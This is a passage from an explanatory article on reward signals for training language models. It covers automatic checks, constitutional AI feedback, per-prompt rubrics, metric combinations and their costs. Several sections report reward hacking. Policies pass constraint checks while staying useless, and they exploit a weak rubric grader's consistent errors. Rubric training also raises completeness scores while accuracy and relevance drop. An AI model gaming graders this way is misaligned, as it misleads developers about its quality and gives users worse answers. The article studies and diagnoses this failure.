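A program, however, checks only what its author wrote into it, so a response can pass a check for avoiding commas and still be useless. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) studies this problem in models trained on about 95,000 prompts, each with one to five checkable constraints. Its remedy adds a small reward based on the likelihood of the response. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) combines rule-based checks with a reward model for instructions that no rule covers. Removing the checks made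 the trained model worse at following instructions, and so did replacing the reward model's graded scores with a yes or no.

### AI feedback and written principles

When a request has no checkable answer, a language model can compare the responses in place of a labeller. Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, gives the judging model written principles and asks which of two responses follows them better. A reward model then trains on those choices. Anthropic used the method to make models less harmful and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. People still choose the principles, but they no longer have to read each harmful exchange.

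Jiang and colleagues tested a simple version of AI feedback without written principles. GPT-4o mini picked the best and worst of five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on those pairs with DPO. Its average score rose from 41.0 to 44.0, close to the 44.5 it reached with a reward model and GRPO. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 37.1 to 52.4, but its MT-Bench score fell from 8.7 to 8.2 out of 10. An OpenAI model also judged MT-Bench, so the labels and at least part of the evaluation may share some biases.

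Principles that apply to every request can be too vague to separate two decent answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained one model with a fixed list of criteria, such as "response is concise", and others with criteria written for each prompt. The model trained with the fixed list did worse, and they attributed this to the list missing what each prompt required. They tested the models on medical and scientific questions, where the important content changes from one prompt to the next. A general rule may work better for refusing dangerous requests, because the same rule covers many of them.

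### A rubric for each prompt

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response to one particular prompt. A language model, called the grader here, decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is that criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues used 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind. A response scores 2.2/2.9 = 0.76 if it advises calling an ambulance (essential), explains why (optional) and avoids a false diagnosis (common mistake), but includes no question about medication (important). An answer check is a rubric with a single criterion.

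They also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better than adding up weights. The next table compares models trained with rewards of that kind on 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
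| AI rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Reference answers helped whether the grader was given them directly or another model turned them into a rubric. But HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics, so a policy that had merely learned to satisfy rubrics would do well on both the reward and the test.

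Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for that in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using as the grader either GPT-4o mini, as Gunjal and colleagues had, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same responses. Early in the medical run with GPT-4o mini, the whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit, and by the end it rejected 65%. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

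The graders made the same kinds of mistake throughout. They gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied what was required, or only matched the general topic. A policy can learn to exploit such consistent errors. The subtitle of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls training "robust to erroneous rewards", which seems to contradict this result. One possible explanation is that random errors mostly cancel out over many responses, unlike errors that always favour the same kind of answer.

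A better grader didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with the stronger grader, three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

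The likely reason is that the rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things a response should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues show only a correlation here, since they didn't test a rebalanced rubric. They also trained each setup only once and relied on AI judges. But the judges preferred the original model's shorter answers, even though AI judges usually favor longer ones.

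Developers don't need to pay for a panel to look for the point where training stops helping. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak grader's reward kept rising almost to the end.

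### How developers combine signals

Each signal misses something, so developers usually combine several. DeepSeek's 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 describes using rules to score answers that a program can check and a reward model to score the rest, including creative writing. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites newer technical reports, including ones from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that rubrics, generative reward models and programmed checks now matter in large-scale training. Even in mathematics, correctness may not be the only thing worth rewarding. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* mentions style, consistency and length, citing 2026 reports from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi.

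Experiments mostly support mixing training signals. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining answer checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can also improve the reward model. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), a policy trained with a rubric-based reward model scored 30.3 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, while policies trained with Bhaskar and colleagues' method scored between 22.4 and 22.8.

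BLEU can still be useful when combined with a reward model. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) reports a quality score of 64.48 with a reward model alone and 65.49 with BLEU alone. Adding BLEU to the reward model with a weight of 0.05 raised the score to 67.25, but doubling that weight lowered it to 66.80. The benefit is less clear for chatbot requests. The average of BLEU and a reward model matched Chatbot Arena users' preferences better than either did alone, but a policy trained on that average scored 43.9, while one trained on BLEU scored 45.3.

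For a narrow task, a specialised metric may be more useful than a general judge. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, tested the 2022 translation metric COMETKiwi on pairs of translations that people had rated similarly. For English into Chinese, it picked the better translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. For Chinese into English, it did so only 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o. Gehrmann also points out that Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward model with ROUGE and not with metrics that compare meanings, so their result is little evidence of how it would perform against such metrics.

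### What each signal costs

BLEU scores a response in about 0.8 milliseconds, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 39. *BLEUBERI*'s main runs scored about 40,000 responses, which would take about half a minute with BLEU and 26 minutes with the reward model, so BLEU saves little time. It saves more in human labels, but only for a developer who would otherwise have to collect comparisons, since anyone can download a good general reward model. References from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all 50,000 prompts cost $237, or about half a cent each. Rubrics are more expensive to use because a language model has to grade every response. With Gunjal and colleagues' settings, one pass through 20,000 prompts means grading 320,000 responses.

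The table shows when each signal fits. A developer whose task has a checkable answer normally starts with the signal in the first row and adds others for qualities the check doesn't measure.

| Signal | Is there a checkable answer? | Are good references available? | Can people judge the output? | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Essential | Only the final answer or a set of tests | Not needed for the reward | Problems with known answers, or tests for code | Ignores everything outside the check |
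| BLEU or another overlap score | Not needed; poor for mathematics | Essential, and close in length to the responses | Needed to check the references | A reference for every prompt | Penalises good answers in other words |
| Reward model trained on human comparisons | Not needed | Not needed | Essential | Tens of thousands of comparisons, or a public reward model | Favours length, agreement and persuasive errors |
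| AI feedback guided by principles | Not needed | Not needed | Needed on a sample, to check the AI judge | A model call for each comparison | Passes on the judge's biases; general principles miss details |
| Rubric for each prompt | Not needed | Very helpful for writing the rubric | Experts should check the rubric and some responses | A rubric for every prompt and a model call for every response | Rewards added content while accuracy and relevance fall |
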